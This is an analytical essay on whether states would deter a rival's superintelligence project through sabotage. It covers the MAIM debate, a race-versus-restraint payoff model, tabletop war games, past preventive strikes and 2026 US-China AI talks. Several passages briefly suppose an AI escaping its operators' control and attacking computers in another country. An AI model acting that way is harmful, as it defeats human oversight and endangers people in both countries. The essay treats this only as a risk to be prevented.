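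A state can sabotage a project in time only if it recognises the danger. Critics including Delaney and Peter Wildeford doubted that governments would see far enough ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that most AI laboratories have lax security. Delaney now expects China to follow American AI closely, but he notes that many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore still fail to recognise the danger.

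David Abecassis, another critic, argued that once AI does all the research, superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. Chan and colleagues' calculation that progress would take about 17 months to become ten times faster supports them. Building new weapons would take longer still, but sabotage would be harder by then because the leader's superintelligence could help defend against it.

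**Red lines.** Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar criticism. It argues that stable deterrence requires a state to communicate a clear line and commit credibly to a costly response, and that MAIM in its current form does not meet these conditions. Delaney adds that a leader could enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

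Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI doing AI research with no human help. They also argue that vague lines can deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals have other reasons to leave the grid alone. The proposed line also comes late, since a laboratory whose AI did 95% of the research might already be far ahead without having crossed it.

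**Escalation.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warned that bad intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that agreed steps of escalation, talks and inspections would reduce it. They are right that these measures would help, but a public threat adds another risk, because a government that has promised to sabotage a project looks weak if it does nothing.

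Rehman and colleagues made a more serious objection. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. In the model above, suppose a mild cyberattack leaves the leader with a score of 55 instead of 30, and both sides put the chance of a decisive lead at 50%. The leader should then race if there is even a one-in-six chance that the follower does nothing. At the original score of 30, the chance that the follower does nothing would have to be better than even. Mild sabotage would therefore do little to deter the leader, and harsh sabotage risks war.

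Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project would be expensive and would slow the leader down even if nobody attacked it. The leader's refusal to negotiate would also show its intentions, and other states could then justify stronger measures.

A trailing state may also lose its milder options, such as hacking, first. The leader would have better AI for both attack and defence, and as that AI improved, physical attacks might be the only option left. Delaney points out that the United States apparently could not tell whether China's longest-range missiles carried conventional or nuclear warheads until they landed, so if China launched a conventional strike with them, it would have to gamble that the United States would wait to find out.

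### One estimate of whether sabotage would work

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his own probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | His probability |
|---|---|
| China comes to expect that it would lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence | About 70% |
| China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | About 60% |
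| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying his three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage and threats force the United States to slow down. The same probabilities imply a 42% chance that China attacks successfully, and a 17% chance that it does so but the United States refuses to back down. By his estimates, then, about two in five successful attacks lead to a confrontation that neither side has agreed to end.

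These are one person's judgements, and nobody has data to check them against. The six-month delay in the second claim is roughly the size of the present American lead, so an attack that succeeded by Delaney's definition could erase that lead if China's own AI kept advancing.

Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for the Americans to back down. Russia is a harder case because it has little AI of its own, so it would lose less from a general halt and has less hope of catching up without one. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

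### The race as a trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They conclude that, under these assumptions, racing is a mistake. If the United States expects to gain such an advantage, China has good reason to attack first. They note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of using AI to create an "eternal 1991", which gives China and Russia a reason to worry.

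They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might think it could win, which requires a close race. Aschenbrenner himself says a two-month lead would leave no time to make the AI safe, so a close race would give up the safety margin he wants the lead to provide.

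Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because if China can't keep pace by spying on the American project, it has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They give each side 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same, so inspections would not have to be very reliable.

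That result depends on winning alone being worth 2 points. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would not race before holding back itself. If it were worth 12, each state would race whatever the other did, which is close to how Aschenbrenner sees the problem. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how good it would be to win.

Katzke and Futerman think winning the race is worth much less than it seems. For a lead to be decisive, AI would have to improve extremely fast, and that is when people are most likely to lose control of it. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Adding the risk of losing control to the earlier model changes the result. If racing carries a one-in-four chance of an uncontrolled AI that leaves both sides with nothing, the leader does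 better by holding back, whatever the follower believes.

A government might race despite the danger. In one example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build unless it is confident that China would also hold back.

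Their optimism about inspections is harder to accept. They concede that states could not control AI in general, because civilian and military AI look nearly the same, but think a superintelligence project would stand out because it needs the very largest data centres. But those data centres also serve ordinary customers. The two researchers acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make a project harder to spot, and algorithms are already improving quickly.

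### Games and past attacks

In Intelligence Rising, the best-known tabletop exercise on this question, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise, drawing on the organisers' observations of 43 games over four years. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, teams that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a losing state would feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already protected its independence.

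The games are useful for finding moves that planners might overlook, but they can't show how likely an attack is. The results are the organisers' impressions, not a controlled comparison of games with different rules. The rules also have players assume that radically transformative AI is possible, whereas a real government would have to be persuaded of this. Attacking is also easier in a game because nobody dies.

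In three actual preventive attacks, the target had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea again in 1969, when China had only a few bombs, but neither government went ahead.

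No state has bombed a nuclear power's weapons programme to stop it from pulling ahead, even though the Soviet Union had reason to fear the American hydrogen bomb. Missile strikes on American data centres therefore look unlikely, but covert sabotage has a better precedent in Stuxnet, which did not start a war.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to talk about these dangers. Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), so the name doesn't limit the talks to AI far beyond human ability.

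Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A warning channel would do nothing about a deliberate attack, but it could help if an AI system escaped its operators' control and attacked computers in the other country, which might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

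Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi makes a more general call for both countries to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

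If both sides kept the agreement, it would reduce the danger of a machine starting a war by mistake. But it doesn't limit how fast either side can develop superintelligence, which is what would frighten a trailing state. Trump told the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

The United States, which has the lead, is already trying to slow China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can use in data centres abroad. China can retaliate economically. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony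 to the United States was due to expire in late November. Restricting mineral exports works more slowly than blowing up a data centre, and the United States could eventually find other suppliers, but export restrictions carry far less risk of nuclear war.

Neither the United States nor China yet behaves as if a few months' lead would be decisive. The United States still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, to China. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind. A government convinced it was about to lose its independence would probably buy every chip it could get.
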